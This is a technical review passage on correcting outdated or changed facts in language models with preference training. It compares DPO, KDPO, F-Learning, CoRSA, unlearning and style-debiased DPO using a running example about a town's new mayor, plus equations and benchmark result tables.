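Using the model's own answer as the rejected sample avoids the mismatch, but someone has to check that the answer is wrong rather than another form of the new one, such as "Mayor Marchetti". The model's most probable wrong answer can also change during training. Once "Ada Brook" has become less likely, it may be "Carl Brook", which is not in the original pair.

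Generated alternatives are useful when there is no old answer, as with Norvale's new harbour master, but they are the least closely related to the model's own output. If the model gives "Lena Voss" almost no probability, that name is an easy negative from the start.

Whatever its source, the rejected answer should use the same words as the chosen one up to the name, so that training contrasts only the name and what follows it. If the chosen answer is a bare name and the rejected one is a full sentence copied from the model, training also teaches the model to give short answers. CPO, ORPO and SimPO are also based on the assumption that the rejected answer should become less likely, which is doubtful for a name that was correct until January 2026.

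### KDPO and the model's current answer

Rozner, Battash and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization*, built a method around the model's own answer. They called it KDPO, for knowledge direct preference optimization. It makes one edit at a time:

1. Copy the current model to serve as the reference model.
2. At each position in the new answer, supply the question and the new answer's earlier tokens, and record the model's most probable next token. Together these tokens form the rejected answer.
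3. Stop if the rejected answer is identical to the new one.
4. Otherwise take eight training steps with the DPO loss, then return to step 2. Stop after ten cycles at most.

An edit took about four cycles and 29 training steps on average. In the Norvale example, the first cycle might give this result:

| Supplied text | Token of the new answer | Model's most probable token |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Ivo | Ada |
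| The question, then "Ivo" | March | March |
| The question, then "Ivo March" | etti | etti |

The rejected answer is "Ada Marchetti", which the model would probably never write by itself. The last two tokens are the same in both answers and have the same context, so they cancel, and training compares only "Ivo" with "Ada".

In ordinary DPO, the rejected answer would be "Ada Brook". Training against it could lead the model to answer "Ada Lovelace", for example, and could damage what it knows about Ada Brook. Rozner and colleagues give the example of teaching a model that Lionel Messi was born in "Milan, Italy" instead of "Rosario, Argentina". Ordinary DPO lowers the probability of "Argentina" after "Rosario", which weakens a true association between the city and its country. KDPO supplies "Milan" before the model predicts the second word, so the model predicts "Italy", which already matches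 the new answer.

The shared context also simplifies the mathematics. The earlier result, in which a contrast moves only two logits, held for names like these only at the first token. In KDPO it holds at every position:

$$\log p(y^+) - \log p(y^-) = \sum_k \left(z_{k,\text{new}} - z_{k,\text{rejected}}\right)$$

The model computes both logits at position k from the question and the first k − 1 tokens of the new answer. The two answers always have the same number of tokens, so the length differences that matter in SimPO would disappear. Rozner and colleagues mention SimPO as a possible way to avoid storing a reference model, but do not test the combination.

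Repeating step 2 should help with displacement too. In the earlier example, training against "Ada" moved most of the probability to "Carl". Ordinary DPO would keep pushing down "Ada", while KDPO would make "Carl" the rejected token in its next cycle. However, the method can stop as soon as the new tokens are the most probable. If "Ivo" has a probability of 0.4 and "Ada" 0.35, a chatbot that samples its answers will still often start with the former mayor's name.

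The experiments used models that are now old. They compared KDPO with ordinary DPO and FT-M, which trains a single layer on the new answer using the supervised loss. They did not test full fine-tuning. The table shows results after 500 successive edits from a dataset of counterfactual facts. Edit success combines reliability and generalization.

| Model | Edit success: FT-M | DPO | KDPO | Locality: FT-M | DPO | KDPO |
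|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 66.1 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 6.6 | 17.4 | 20.1 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 74.7 | 77.1 | 84.5 | 43.4 | 20.8 | 43.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 93.5 | 80.6 | 92.8 | 18.1 | 28.0 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.6 | 79.1 | 84.5 | 4.7 | 18.1 | 32.8 |

Ordinary DPO, with the old answer as the rejected sample, did not clearly teach the new answers better than FT-M, and it did much worse on Llama 2. It usually disturbed unrelated answers less, although on Qwen it disturbed them more. KDPO matched or beat DPO in nearly every column. Unlike DPO, it updates the rejected answer during training, generates it with the new answer as context, and uses that same context in the loss, but Rozner and colleagues did not test these three changes separately. KDPO's advantage over FT-M could also come from its reference model or its stopping rule.

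After only 100 edits, KDPO had no consistent advantage over DPO. One of its larger reported gains after 500 edits looks like a copying error. In the comparison with DPO, KDPO's scores for Llama 2 on ZsRE, including a locality of 50.5, are identical to its scores on another dataset. In the main results, its locality for Llama 2 on ZsRE is 38.9, below DPO's 41.8.

On three general benchmarks, Llama 2 averaged 62.8% before editing. After 500 counterfactual edits it averaged 61.9% with KDPO, 58.7% with DPO and 54.0% with FT-M. The scores for the edits themselves would probably be lower in free generation, because the test seems to have supplied the correct earlier tokens. This would explain fragments such as "us Blue Jackbers" in the sample outputs. Some of the edits were nonsense, such as teaching the model that the ecological status of the Bali myna is "myna".

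### Superseded medical advice

Medicine is a natural application because a doctor who follows an outdated guideline can harm a patient. In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 195 current recommendations from guidelines on HIV and diabetes. They wrote a contradictory version of each by hand, for example by changing an age limit from 60 to 70 or replacing one drug with another. They call these versions "pseudo-outdated" because they may never have appeared in any guideline. So although the study is about outdated knowledge, its rejected answers were written for the study rather than taken from old guidelines.

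A language model turned the 390 statements into 4,290 patient scenarios, and the tested models had to endorse or reject the advice in each one. They were much better at endorsing good advice than at rejecting bad advice. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the pseudo-outdated ones.

Wu and colleagues used DPO to train a rank-8 LoRA adapter for three smaller models. The chosen response endorsed the current recommendation, and the rejected response endorsed the altered one. Training continued until the model got every pair right. As an alternative, they used retrieval, which added the two most relevant current recommendations to the prompt and found the right one in 92% of scenarios.

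The clearest results concern how often models contradict themselves. The conflict ratio measures this as the share of pairs where a model endorsed both versions, out of those where it endorsed at least one.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Retrieval | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| DPO | 0.43 | Below 0.34 |
| DPO and retrieval | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Llama had learned to prefer the current recommendation in all 195 pairs, but this hardly reduced its contradictions when the advice appeared in a patient's story. Retrieval made these contradictions more common. An altered recommendation shares most of its wording with the current one, so a model may treat the retrieved text as support for both versions. DPO and retrieval together worked best on all three models, for both contradictions and overall accuracy.

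DPO had an advantage in this comparison because its training data contained the exact false recommendations that models had to reject in the test, while the retrieval system had only the current ones. The comparison would have been fairer if each retrieved recommendation had included a note such as "this replaces the earlier limit of 70".

The study does not show whether the rejected answers helped, because it has no supervised model trained on the current recommendations alone. Wu and colleagues could have trained one with little extra effort. They prefer DPO partly because they think supervised training needs a carefully prepared set of questions and answers, but their prompts and chosen responses already form such a set.

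### Forgetting first, then learning

An engineer can also remove the old answer in a separate step before teaching the new one. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Forgetting before Learning*, call their version F-Learning. They first fine-tune the model on the old answers, which seems like the wrong direction, but the purpose is to find out how the weights change when the model learns them. They then subtract a multiple of that change from the original weights:

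$$\theta' = \theta - \lambda(\theta_{\text{old}} - \theta)$$

Here θ is the original weights, θ_old is the weights after training on the old answers, and λ sets how strong the forgetting is. If a weight rises from 1.00 to 1.10 during that training and λ is 0.3, the forgetting step sets it to 0.97. The model then goes through ordinary supervised training on the new answers.

The table gives results for Llama 2 7B.

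| Training | ZsRE: reliability | ZsRE: generalization | CounterFact: reliability | CounterFact: generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 43.1% | 42.2% | 30.6% | 23.2% |
| LoRA after forgetting | 46.9% | 46.2% | 31.2% | 23.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.0% | 74.7% | 66.0% | 44.1% |
| Full fine-tuning after forgetting | 84.7% | 81.5% | 69.5% | 45.6% |
| Full fine-tuning after forgetting with LoRA | 82.4% | 77.4% | 78.7% | 51.7% |

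The training data for the new answers were the same with and without forgetting, so this comparison tests the effect of using the old answer better than the medical study does. Most gains were a few percentage points, but on BLOOM-7B, an older model, full fine-tuning scored 44.6% on ZsRE without forgetting and 44.8% with it.

Two features of the experiment favor the method. First, Ni and colleagues trained the models on the old answers for three epochs before the experiment, so that there would be something to forget, and then used the same questions and wording in the forgetting step. A fact from pretraining is harder to remove this way because the model learned it from many different texts. If the model already gives "Ada Brook" a high probability, further training on that answer produces a small gradient, and the change in the weights may reflect the question format more than the fact.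 Second, Ni and colleagues chose λ separately for each setting, with values from 0.05 to 3.

The low LoRA scores are weak evidence about LoRA in general. The adapters covered only some of the attention matrices, and in the Llama 2 experiments they were trained at the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, although LoRA usually needs a much higher one.

Ni and colleagues also report that subtracting the parameter changes produced by full fine-tuning sometimes destroyed the model's basic abilities, so they tried LoRA for the forgetting step. In one example, the model had learned that "Riders in the Sky" created *Call the Doctor*. After forgetting, it answered "Doctor Who", which was also wrong. It learned the target answer only in the second stage.

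### Widening the margin

Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on whether using the old answer as a rejected sample helps. In *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, they test their method, CoRSA, with and without the old answer. CoRSA trains a rank-32 LoRA adapter on the sum of a supervised loss on the new answer and a DPO loss on the old and new answers. This is close to CPO, but it keeps DPO's reference model, which CPO removes.

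Their argument concerns what happens when an engineer later trains the same adapter on other facts. Let m be the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the old one, and γ its value after the first update. If later training changes the adapter's weights by Δ, then

$$m_{\text{later}} \ge \gamma + \nabla m \cdot \Delta - \frac{\kappa}{2}\lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

The second term depends on whether the later training pushes towards the old answer. In the third term, κ limits how sharply the margin curves as the weights change. Suppose the second term is −0.5, κ is 4 and Δ has length 0.5. The third term is then also −0.5, so a starting margin of 2 stays above zero, but a starting margin of 0.5 may not. The engineer can't know the later facts in advance, but can aim for a large margin and low curvature.

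CoRSA uses the preference pairs to try to widen the margin and sharpness-aware minimization to try to lower the curvature. At each step, it moves the adapter's weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the weights it started from. This favors regions where small changes in the weights raise the loss only slightly. When the supervised and preference gradients conflict, CoRSA also removes from each the part that opposes the other. A training step for Llama-3.1-8B took 3.1 seconds instead of 1.3.

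The next table gives accuracy on reworded or related questions. MQuAKE includes questions that chain several facts.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: CounterFact | Llama-3.1-8B: MQuAKE | Qwen-3-4B: CounterFact | Qwen-3-4B: MQuAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised LoRA | 49.3% | 91.0% | 25.3% | 47.5% |
| With pairs, without flattening | 52.8% | 92.2% | 27.4% | 49.1% |
| With flattening, without pairs | 61.1% | 95.5% | 29.0% | 55.0% |
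| Full CoRSA | 66.3% | 96.5% | 39.7% | 67.2% |

Without the sharpness-aware step (flattening), adding the old answer improved accuracy by one to four percentage points. With it, the gain was still small for Llama but 11 to 12 points for Qwen. The questions and new answers were the same throughout, so better data cannot explain these gains. The small gains are not surprising, because DPO with β = 0.1 initially gives each answer's gradient a weight of 0.05, a twentieth of the weight that supervised training gives the new answer's. Nguyen and colleagues do not explain why the pairs helped Qwen so much more with flattening.

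They also counted how often Qwen still gave the old answer to the same reworded questions. Subtracting the shares of both kinds of answer from 100% gives the approximate share of other answers.

| Dataset and training | New answer | Old answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, supervised LoRA | 25.3% | 9.8% | 64.9% |
| CounterFact, CoRSA | 39.7% | 1.3% | 59.0% |
| ZsRE, supervised LoRA | 69.0% | 6.8% | 24.2% |
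| ZsRE, CoRSA | 72.1% | 2.2% | 25.7% |
| MQuAKE, supervised LoRA | 47.5% | 3.6% | 49.0% |
| MQuAKE, CoRSA | 67.2% | 0.0% | 32.8% |

CoRSA almost eliminated the old answers, but even with supervised training alone, most failures were third answers, which matched neither the old fact nor the new one. In one example, the researchers taught Llama that Edina High School is in Pennsylvania instead of Minnesota. When the question was reworded, the supervised model answered "Ireland" and the CoRSA model answered "England". Making "Minnesota" less likely does not directly address either error. The targets in CounterFact are false, which may make third answers more common than they would be for a real change, such as a new mayor.

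The old answer matters more when updates continue. After further training on a second dataset, Qwen returned to old answers in 17.1% of cases with supervised LoRA, 10.5% with F-Learning and 7.7% with CoRSA. For Llama the figures were 11.5%, 8.3% and 3.7%. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat this test without the pairs, so flattening may account for much of the improvement. In a separate test with a series of dated changes, CoRSA reduced Llama's loss of facts unrelated to the later updates from 55.3% to 27.5%.

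F-Learning's results here confirm that its forgetting step can reduce a model's general performance. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Qwen scored 71.7% before the updates. It scored 58% to 60% after F-Learning and about 71% or more after CoRSA.

### Suppressing the old answer without a replacement

Machine unlearning goes further and does not require teaching the model a particular new answer. Liu and colleagues argue that this suits code, where several continuations can be correct. A programmer checking whether an object is near its goal might use the outdated function torch.norm, its replacement torch.linalg.norm, or a different test based on torch.abs. Training the model always to use the official replacement could needlessly make the torch.abs test less likely.

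They tested eight methods on three coding models with 1.3 to 3 billion weights, using rank-16 LoRA. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, reverses supervised training by raising the loss on the outdated code. Gradient difference does the same but also trains normally on code the model should retain. For each example, this retained code was a completion with the up-to-date or alternative function that the original model had used most often. The other methods included random replacement labels, DPO, and two related methods that use only the rejected answer.

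Gradient ascent, random labels and SimNPO (a relative of DPO with no reference model) reduced the use of outdated functions to below 6% on average. They also reduced the use of the replacements and other useful functions, and made unrelated code worse. DPO and NPO, which keep a reference model, did less damage but left more outdated functions in place. Gradient difference gave the best balance between removing outdated functions and limiting damage.

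The contrast between gradient ascent and gradient difference is the most useful result for correcting facts. Both lower the probability of the old answer, but gradient difference also gives the model something to learn. This is consistent with the case for the supervised term in CPO and ORPO. The argument for leaving the replacement open is much weaker for Norvale, because it has only one mayor. If training only lowers the probability of "Ada Brook", the model will give its next most probable name, which could be "Carl Brook".

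The weak result for DPO should not count against preference pairs in general, because the preferred response was "I don't know", which is useless as a line of code and gave the model no correct alternative. Liu and colleagues also set β to 1. The training signal fades early at that value, which may be why DPO and NPO left more of the old behavior in place.

Functions that became outdated after a model's training cut-off were considerably harder to suppress than those that became outdated before it. This is probably because the training data of the earlier models showed only the old function in use, while that of later models also included the new one. Most knowledge updates are of the harder kind because they correct facts that changed after the cut-off.

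### Old answers inside supervised exercises

The old answer can also appear in supervised training data, where the model learns to tell it apart from the new one. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) tried this with American cancer guidelines in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*. They prompted Qwen3-4B to classify each current recommendation as correct or incorrect. For each one it classified as incorrect, they recorded the alternative it gave and an explanation of the difference. Because the model generated these alternatives, they do not necessarily match any earlier guideline.

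Gemini 3.1 Pro turned this material into 2,530 exercises in each of four formats. Three formats covered one patient at a time, with a short-answer question, a multiple-choice question with several correct options, or a blank to fill in. The fourth, extended matching, covered two or more related patients with a shared list of options. In a Norvale version, the options might be Brook, Marchetti and several other officials, and the questions might be who is mayor now, who was mayor in 2024 and who leads the council.

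Huang and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on each set. In their main test, SEER-Bench, the model must work out the stage of the cancer in 1,992 cases from a US cancer registry. They also checked whether the model had kept its broader medical skills, using HealthBench Professional, a test based on real conversations with clinicians.

| Method | SEER-Bench accuracy | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
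| No update | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Extended matching | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Short answer | 62.7% | 0.253 |
| Multiple choice | 61.7% | 0.243 |
| Fill in the blank | 61.5% | 0.237 |
| Retrieval | 59.6% | 0.177 |

Extended matching was the best format on both tests, and the pattern was the same with Llama-3.1-8B. The editing method RECIPE scored nearly as high on SEER-Bench (63.8%), but its HealthBench score fell to 0.099. Supervised exercises therefore taught the material without the broader losses that came with retrieval and editing, and the best format slightly improved the model's other medical answers.

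Extended matching exercises contain more patients, 2.7 on average, so Huang and colleagues checked whether this explained the format's lead. They enlarged the other three sets until each had as many patient questions. Those sets then took about 2.7 times as many training tokens, but the best of them reached only 63.4%. They also tried keeping the matching format but grouping unrelated patients and options. Accuracy fell to 62.5%, so grouping similar cases accounted for much of the advantage.

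These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the old answers, because all four formats included them. The gain of four to seven points over the original model could come from the old answers, the current recommendations, or practice with realistic patients. The results suggest that practice played a large part. Accuracy rose by 7.9 points on cases whose staging rules had changed often and by 6.3 points on cases whose rules had changed less. If training had helped mainly by displacing outdated knowledge, the second gain should have been much smaller.

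An older test gives a more direct sign that outdated answers became less common. Only 43.8% of its lung cancer questions have answers that still agree with the current guideline. Qwen's score on these questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2% after extended matching, and also fell with the other formats. Lower scores would be expected if Qwen had stopped giving outdated answers, but they could also mean that it had become worse at lung cancer questions in general.

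Training on supervised exercises affects the old answer differently than a preference loss does. The generated material contained both answers, with a reason for each. If the model learned to write both, training also made the old recommendation more probable, but only in a context that marked it as outdated. For Norvale, the equivalent text would be "Ivo Marchetti, who succeeded Ada Brook in January 2026", which teaches the new fact and keeps the old one with the date of the change. A fifth set of exercises, with the same patients but no old answers, would have shown whether including the old answers helped.

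## When the rejected answer is correct, or once was

A rejected answer can be correct if it is sampled from a model that has already learned the new fact. Suppose an engineer trains the model on news reports from Norvale, then uses its answer to "Who is the mayor of Norvale?" as the rejected answer. The model may write "The mayor of Norvale is Ivo Marchetti", which differs from the chosen answer, "Ivo Marchetti", only in wording. Preference training would then make a correct answer less likely. Outdated answers raise a similar problem, since "Ada Brook" is wrong today but still answers a question about who was mayor in 2024.

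### Storing a fact and producing it

How much this matters depends on what preference training still has to do. A model answers correctly when it has stored the fact and also produces it, which Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, write as a product:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{produced} \mid \text{stored})$$

The equation leaves out lucky guesses. If a model has stored 90% of a list of facts and produces 60% of those when asked, it scores 54%. Raising the share it produces to 80% would lift the score to 72% without adding any facts to the weights. Training that makes correct answers less likely lowers that share.

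For facts from pretraining, the second factor leaves a lot of room for improvement. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the test facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages. Without reasoning first, it recalled only 63.3% and 84.6% of these stored facts, respectively. In models built for reasoning, thinking before answering recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

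### PASTA

An earlier experiment by the authors of the equation tests storage and elicitation in separate stages. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *PASTA*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the contents of 128 Japanese entertainment news articles that appeared after its cut-off date. Each round of training had three stages:

1. Continued pretraining on 200 paraphrases of each article.
2. Supervised fine-tuning on 50 question-answer pairs per article.
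3. DPO on the same questions, with the correct answer as the chosen one and the model's own current answer as the rejected one, much as in KDPO.

Training a rank-128 LoRA adapter with the full method raised accuracy on newly written questions from 2% to 54% after one round, and accuracy peaked at 68% in the fifth. Seven rounds of supervised fine-tuning alone reached 26%. With ten times as many question-answer pairs, the full method reached 82% after two rounds.

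They also left out one stage at a time, for six rounds:

| Stages | Best score on new questions | Average over six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 68% | 64% |
| Without DPO | 46% | 35% |
| Without continued pretraining | 32% | 23% |
| Without supervised fine-tuning | 30% | 21% |

Each score comes from only 100 questions, which a language model graded. In the first round, the full method and the version without DPO scored 38% and 25% after the same two stages, before they diverged, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The full method's lead is larger than this 13-point gap, but the order of the bottom two rows means little.

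The round-by-round scores suggest that DPO mostly helped the model recall facts it had already learned from the articles. On the training questions, DPO raised scores by an average of 25 percentage points when the model had also trained on the articles, and by 8 when it had not. Some of the gain could still be ordinary learning, because DPO also raises the probability of the correct answers.

Many of the errors DPO corrected were unnecessary additions to answers. In the fourth round, the model scored 65% after training on the articles, 49% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after DPO. One question was which three songs by the singer Fujii Kaze had topped a chart. After supervised fine-tuning in the first round, the model named all three correctly but invented the claim that one of them had been number one for six weeks in a row. After DPO, it gave only the three songs. The grader failed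 any answer that contradicted the article, so shorter answers had an advantage.

The rejected answer in that pair contained the right songs. After supervised fine-tuning, the model answered 33–49% of the sampled training questions correctly, depending on the round, so a similar share of the rejected answers must have been correct. DPO helped anyway, perhaps because more than half of the rejected answers were wrong.

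### Earlier work on facts the model already knows

Older work on factuality gives cleaner evidence that preference training can bring out stored facts, because it taught no new ones. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 people from Llama-1-7B. They scored each biography in one of two ways, by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported or by how consistently the model repeated each claim when asked about it again. They then used DPO to train models to prefer the higher-scoring biographies, and tested them on 59 other people. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

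| Training | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% |
| DPO, scored with Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% |
| DPO, scored by consistency | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% |

The model could hardly have learned these facts from biographies of other people. Training with the Wikipedia scores led it to make more correct claims and fewer wrong ones, while training with the consistency scores only taught it to leave out wrong claims. GPT-4 also judged about two thirds of the texts from the model trained with the Wikipedia scores to be less conversational than the supervised model's.

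In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such gains extend to other tasks, using five objectives including CPO. They trained all the weights of two Llama models on pairs of biographies. They then added pairs about single facts that the model had only partly learned, which they found by repeatedly asking it whether a statement was true and keeping the statements on which its answers varied. The table shows CPO's results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The average includes a fourth test, of open-ended explanations.

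| Training | Biographies | Short factual questions | Questions with a false premise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 74.3 | 82.9 | 78.2 |
| CPO on biographies | 91.3 | 67.2 | 59.9 | 72.5 |
| CPO on biographies and half-known facts | 90.2 | 75.4 | 92.4 | 81.9 |

CPO improved the biographies but made the model worse at short questions about other subjects. DPO had the same effect, scoring 70.2 on the short questions. Adding pairs about half-known facts reversed this decline, but most of the gain in the average came from questions with a false premise, which resemble the true-or-false exercises in the added pairs. With Llama-2-7B, adding these pairs raised CPO's average by less than one point.

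### When most rejected answers are correct

A model that has already been trained on documents about a subject has learned part of the material, and many of its sampled answers are correct. In their later study, Yamamoto and Kawahara trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic text about 265 articles, many of them short stories, and then sampled its answers to questions about them. A judge model, gpt-5-mini, compared each answer with the article, and about two thirds passed as factually correct. On a second dataset of simple dated facts, 85% of the answers from a Llama-3.1 model passed.

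One question asked how a character named Charlie, the last man on Earth, responds to the sight of the Chrysler Building. The chosen answer reasons briefly and the sampled answer reasons at greater length, but both pick option C. DPO still raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the sampled one.

The Norvale pair shows why this can damage the fact. The name follows different words in the two answers, so its probability does not cancel out when DPO compares them. DPO would raise the probability of "Ivo" at the start of an answer but lower it after "The mayor of Norvale is". The rejected answers were also consistently longer, averaging 135 words against 61 in the multiple-choice pairs. The two answers therefore differ in style in almost every pair, but in facts in only a third.

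### Inverting the style-only pairs

Yamamoto and Kawahara keep the correct answers in the data but reverse their role. When the rejected answer is wrong, training proceeds as in ordinary DPO. When it is correct, training raises the sampled answer and lowers the chosen one, with a smaller or larger weight:

$$L = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta) & \text{if the rejected answer is wrong} \\ -w \log \sigma(-\beta\Delta) & \text{if it is correct} \end{cases} \qquad w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

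Here Δ, the expression in square brackets in the DPO loss, measures how far training has widened the gap between the two answers, and p is the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong.

The paper illustrates the weight with five pairs. The answers differ in both fact and style in two pairs, and only in style in the other three. Suppose each difference pushes the model by one unit. With p = 2/5, the weight is (2/5)/(3/5) = 2/3. The table adds two alternatives to the paper's example to show why the method neither drops the style-only pairs nor inverts them at full strength.

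| Treatment of the three style-only pairs | Total push on style | Total push on fact |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| Dropped | 2 | 2 |
| Inverted, weight 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 |
| Inverted, weight 2/3 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 |

The cancellation happens only if style differs in the same way in every pair and every pair starts with the same strength of push. DPO meets the second condition at the start of training, when Δ is zero for every pair, but not afterwards.

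Inversion also had the side effect of making the model less likely to produce the token that ends a response, because all the chosen answers ended with that token and inversion lowered their probability in most pairs. In early runs, the model repeated one sentence until it hit the length limit. Yamamoto and Kawahara therefore left the token out of the preference loss. They also added a penalty that applies whenever a correct sampled answer becomes less likely than under the reference model.

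### Results on QuALITY

The 265 articles come from QuALITY, a reading test with four options per question. The models answered its 4,609 questions without seeing the articles. Every preference run started from the same model and trained all the weights, and the table shows the best checkpoint from each run. SamPO is a version of DPO that scores an equal number of tokens from each answer, so answer length matters less.

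| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 41.24% |
| Continued pretraining on the synthetic text | 56.21% |
| Then DPO, as originally configured | 52.77% |
| Then DPO, at half the learning rate | 56.01% |
| Then DPO, only on pairs with a wrong rejected answer | 56.13% |
| Then SamPO | 57.32% |
| Then style-debiased DPO | 59.17% |

The last four rows use the same learning rate. Lowering the learning rate removed most of the damage seen in the original DPO run, so the finding that still holds on this test is that DPO did not help, even when none of the rejected answers were correct.

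The corrected method's gain is less certain than it appears in the table. With three random seeds, its best checkpoints scored 59.17%, 59.91% and 56.57%, an average of 58.55% with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. The lowest score is only 0.36 points above the starting model's. Choosing the best checkpoint by its score on the test questions also inflates every method's score in the table. At the end of training, the three runs averaged 56.83%, and one had fallen below the starting model.

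Part of the paper's evidence for the inversion is that accuracy fell to 55.82% without it. But that run used twice the learning rate, and the full method reached only 56.61% at that rate. The comparison with DPO is fairer because both methods used the same learning rate. The full method reached 59.17% and DPO reached 56.01%, although DPO was run with only one seed.

In practice, the style effects did not cancel. The starting model's answers averaged 28 words, and DPO shortened them to 15. After style-debiased DPO, they averaged 200 words at the best checkpoint, because the inverted pairs had favored the model's longer answers. The method may have worked by lengthening the answers. When asked why a character named Baxter couldn't use his own bathroom, the starting model and the DPO model simply gave a wrong option. The style-debiased model's answer began with the fact that the captain kept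 the bathroom locked to stop Baxter from leaving the ship, and then gave the right option. This resembles the recovery of stored facts through reasoning that Calderon and colleagues observed.

Recalling the story first did not always help. The corrected model reliably answered 443 questions that the other two got wrong, but the reverse was true for 303, and some of its wrong answers included a coherent but invented version of the story. The study did not test supervised training on the model's own correct long answers, which would have shown whether the extra reasoning was enough by itself.

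If the gain is real, the best checkpoint achieved it with only 10.9 million tokens of preference data. Yamamoto and Kawahara estimate that continued pretraining would have needed another 409 million tokens to reach the same accuracy, though they base this on a single point on a published curve.

### Facts that were true for a period

An outdated answer is correct or incorrect depending on the date in the question. *History Matters* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the AToKE benchmark to test this. It contains 8,820 chains of dated facts, taken from a knowledge base drawn largely from Wikipedia and extended with invented future facts so that there is always something new to teach. One chain concerns the footballer Brian Kidd, who played for Manchester United from 1967 to 1974 and for Arsenal from 1974 to 1976. The questions cover both the old and the new fact, with and without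 dates. Those without dates use words such as "previous" for the old fact.

Direct weight editing almost erased the old facts. ROME, which rewrites a single matrix, taught GPT-J the new answer to 99.99% of the dated questions, but the edited model gave the old answer to only 2.41% of the questions about the earlier period. When Yin and colleagues edited in both the old and new facts with their dates, recall of the old facts rose to 20.25% with ROME and 30.31% with MEMIT, a related method that changes several layers.

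Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, explain why such edits fail. Methods like ROME change the weights that process the last token of the subject's name. At that point, the model's internal vectors for "Norvale" in a question about 2024 and in one about 2026 are almost identical, so an edit there has almost the same effect on both. Information about the date affects the answer only in later layers. They instead find a single change to the subject's vector that gives the old answer when the prompt has the old date, and the new answer when it has the new date or no date. On their own benchmark, this beat the best earlier method by 33.7 points on undated questions about the current fact, so the weak results on AToKE are not a fixed limit of weight editing.

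Editing can also cause conflicts when the model already partly knows the new fact. On a test of real changes, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct answered 60.8% of two-step questions correctly before any edit. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) reports that editing in these facts still produced conflict rates of up to 33.7% with one method and 30.1% with another. Training on the transition from the old fact to the new one cut the rate to 0.5%.

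Yamamoto and Kawahara used AToKE for their main experiment. For each of 8,819 cases, they wrote sentences stating the old and new facts with and without dates, paraphrased each sentence ten times, and generated a question for every version. They continued pretraining Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all of this, then trained it on 387,287 preference pairs.

| Training | New fact, dated | New fact, undated | Old fact, dated | Old fact, undated | Overall |
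|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 1.1% | 17.9% | 11.5% | 8.6% |
| Continued pretraining | 90.5% | 88.0% | 78.2% | 97.4% | 88.5% |
| Then DPO | 60.8% | 63.3% | 82.3% | 88.7% | 73.8% |
| Then style-debiased DPO | 98.5% | 98.9% | 95.4% | 99.8% | 98.2% |

With the same questions and chosen answers, DPO lowered overall accuracy by almost 15 points, while the corrected version raised it by almost 10. These experiments used a single seed, but the differences are much larger than the seed-to-seed variation on QuALITY. Most of DPO's damage was to accuracy on the new facts. The paper's explanation, that DPO makes correct answers less likely in general, does not explain why accuracy on the old facts fell less.

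The result is weaker evidence about preserving old knowledge. Before training, the model could answer only about 15% of the questions about old facts, and the training data then included both the old and the new facts. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can learn two dated facts without confusing them. The result also can't be compared directly with ROME's scores, which came from an older model and were graded differently.

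It also does not clearly separate storing new facts from eliciting facts the model already stored. In 15% of the pairs the model's answer was wrong, and raising the probability of the chosen answer in those pairs may have taught it a fact it had not stored. Supervised training on the same chosen answers would have helped to settle this.

Yamamoto and Kawahara repeated the experiment on two other models:

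| Model | Rejected answers that were wrong | Continued pretraining | Then DPO | Then style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.8% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 73.4% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

DPO did the least damage to Gemma, whose rejected answers were mostly wrong, which fits the paper's explanation. But correct rejected answers cannot fully explain these results. Llama and Qwen had almost the same share of them, yet Qwen lost more than twice as much. DPO also failed to improve Gemma, even though nearly three quarters of its pairs contained an error to correct. Answer length may explain part of this. The rejected answer was longer than the chosen one in 57% of Llama's pairs, 92% of Qwen's and all of Gemma's.

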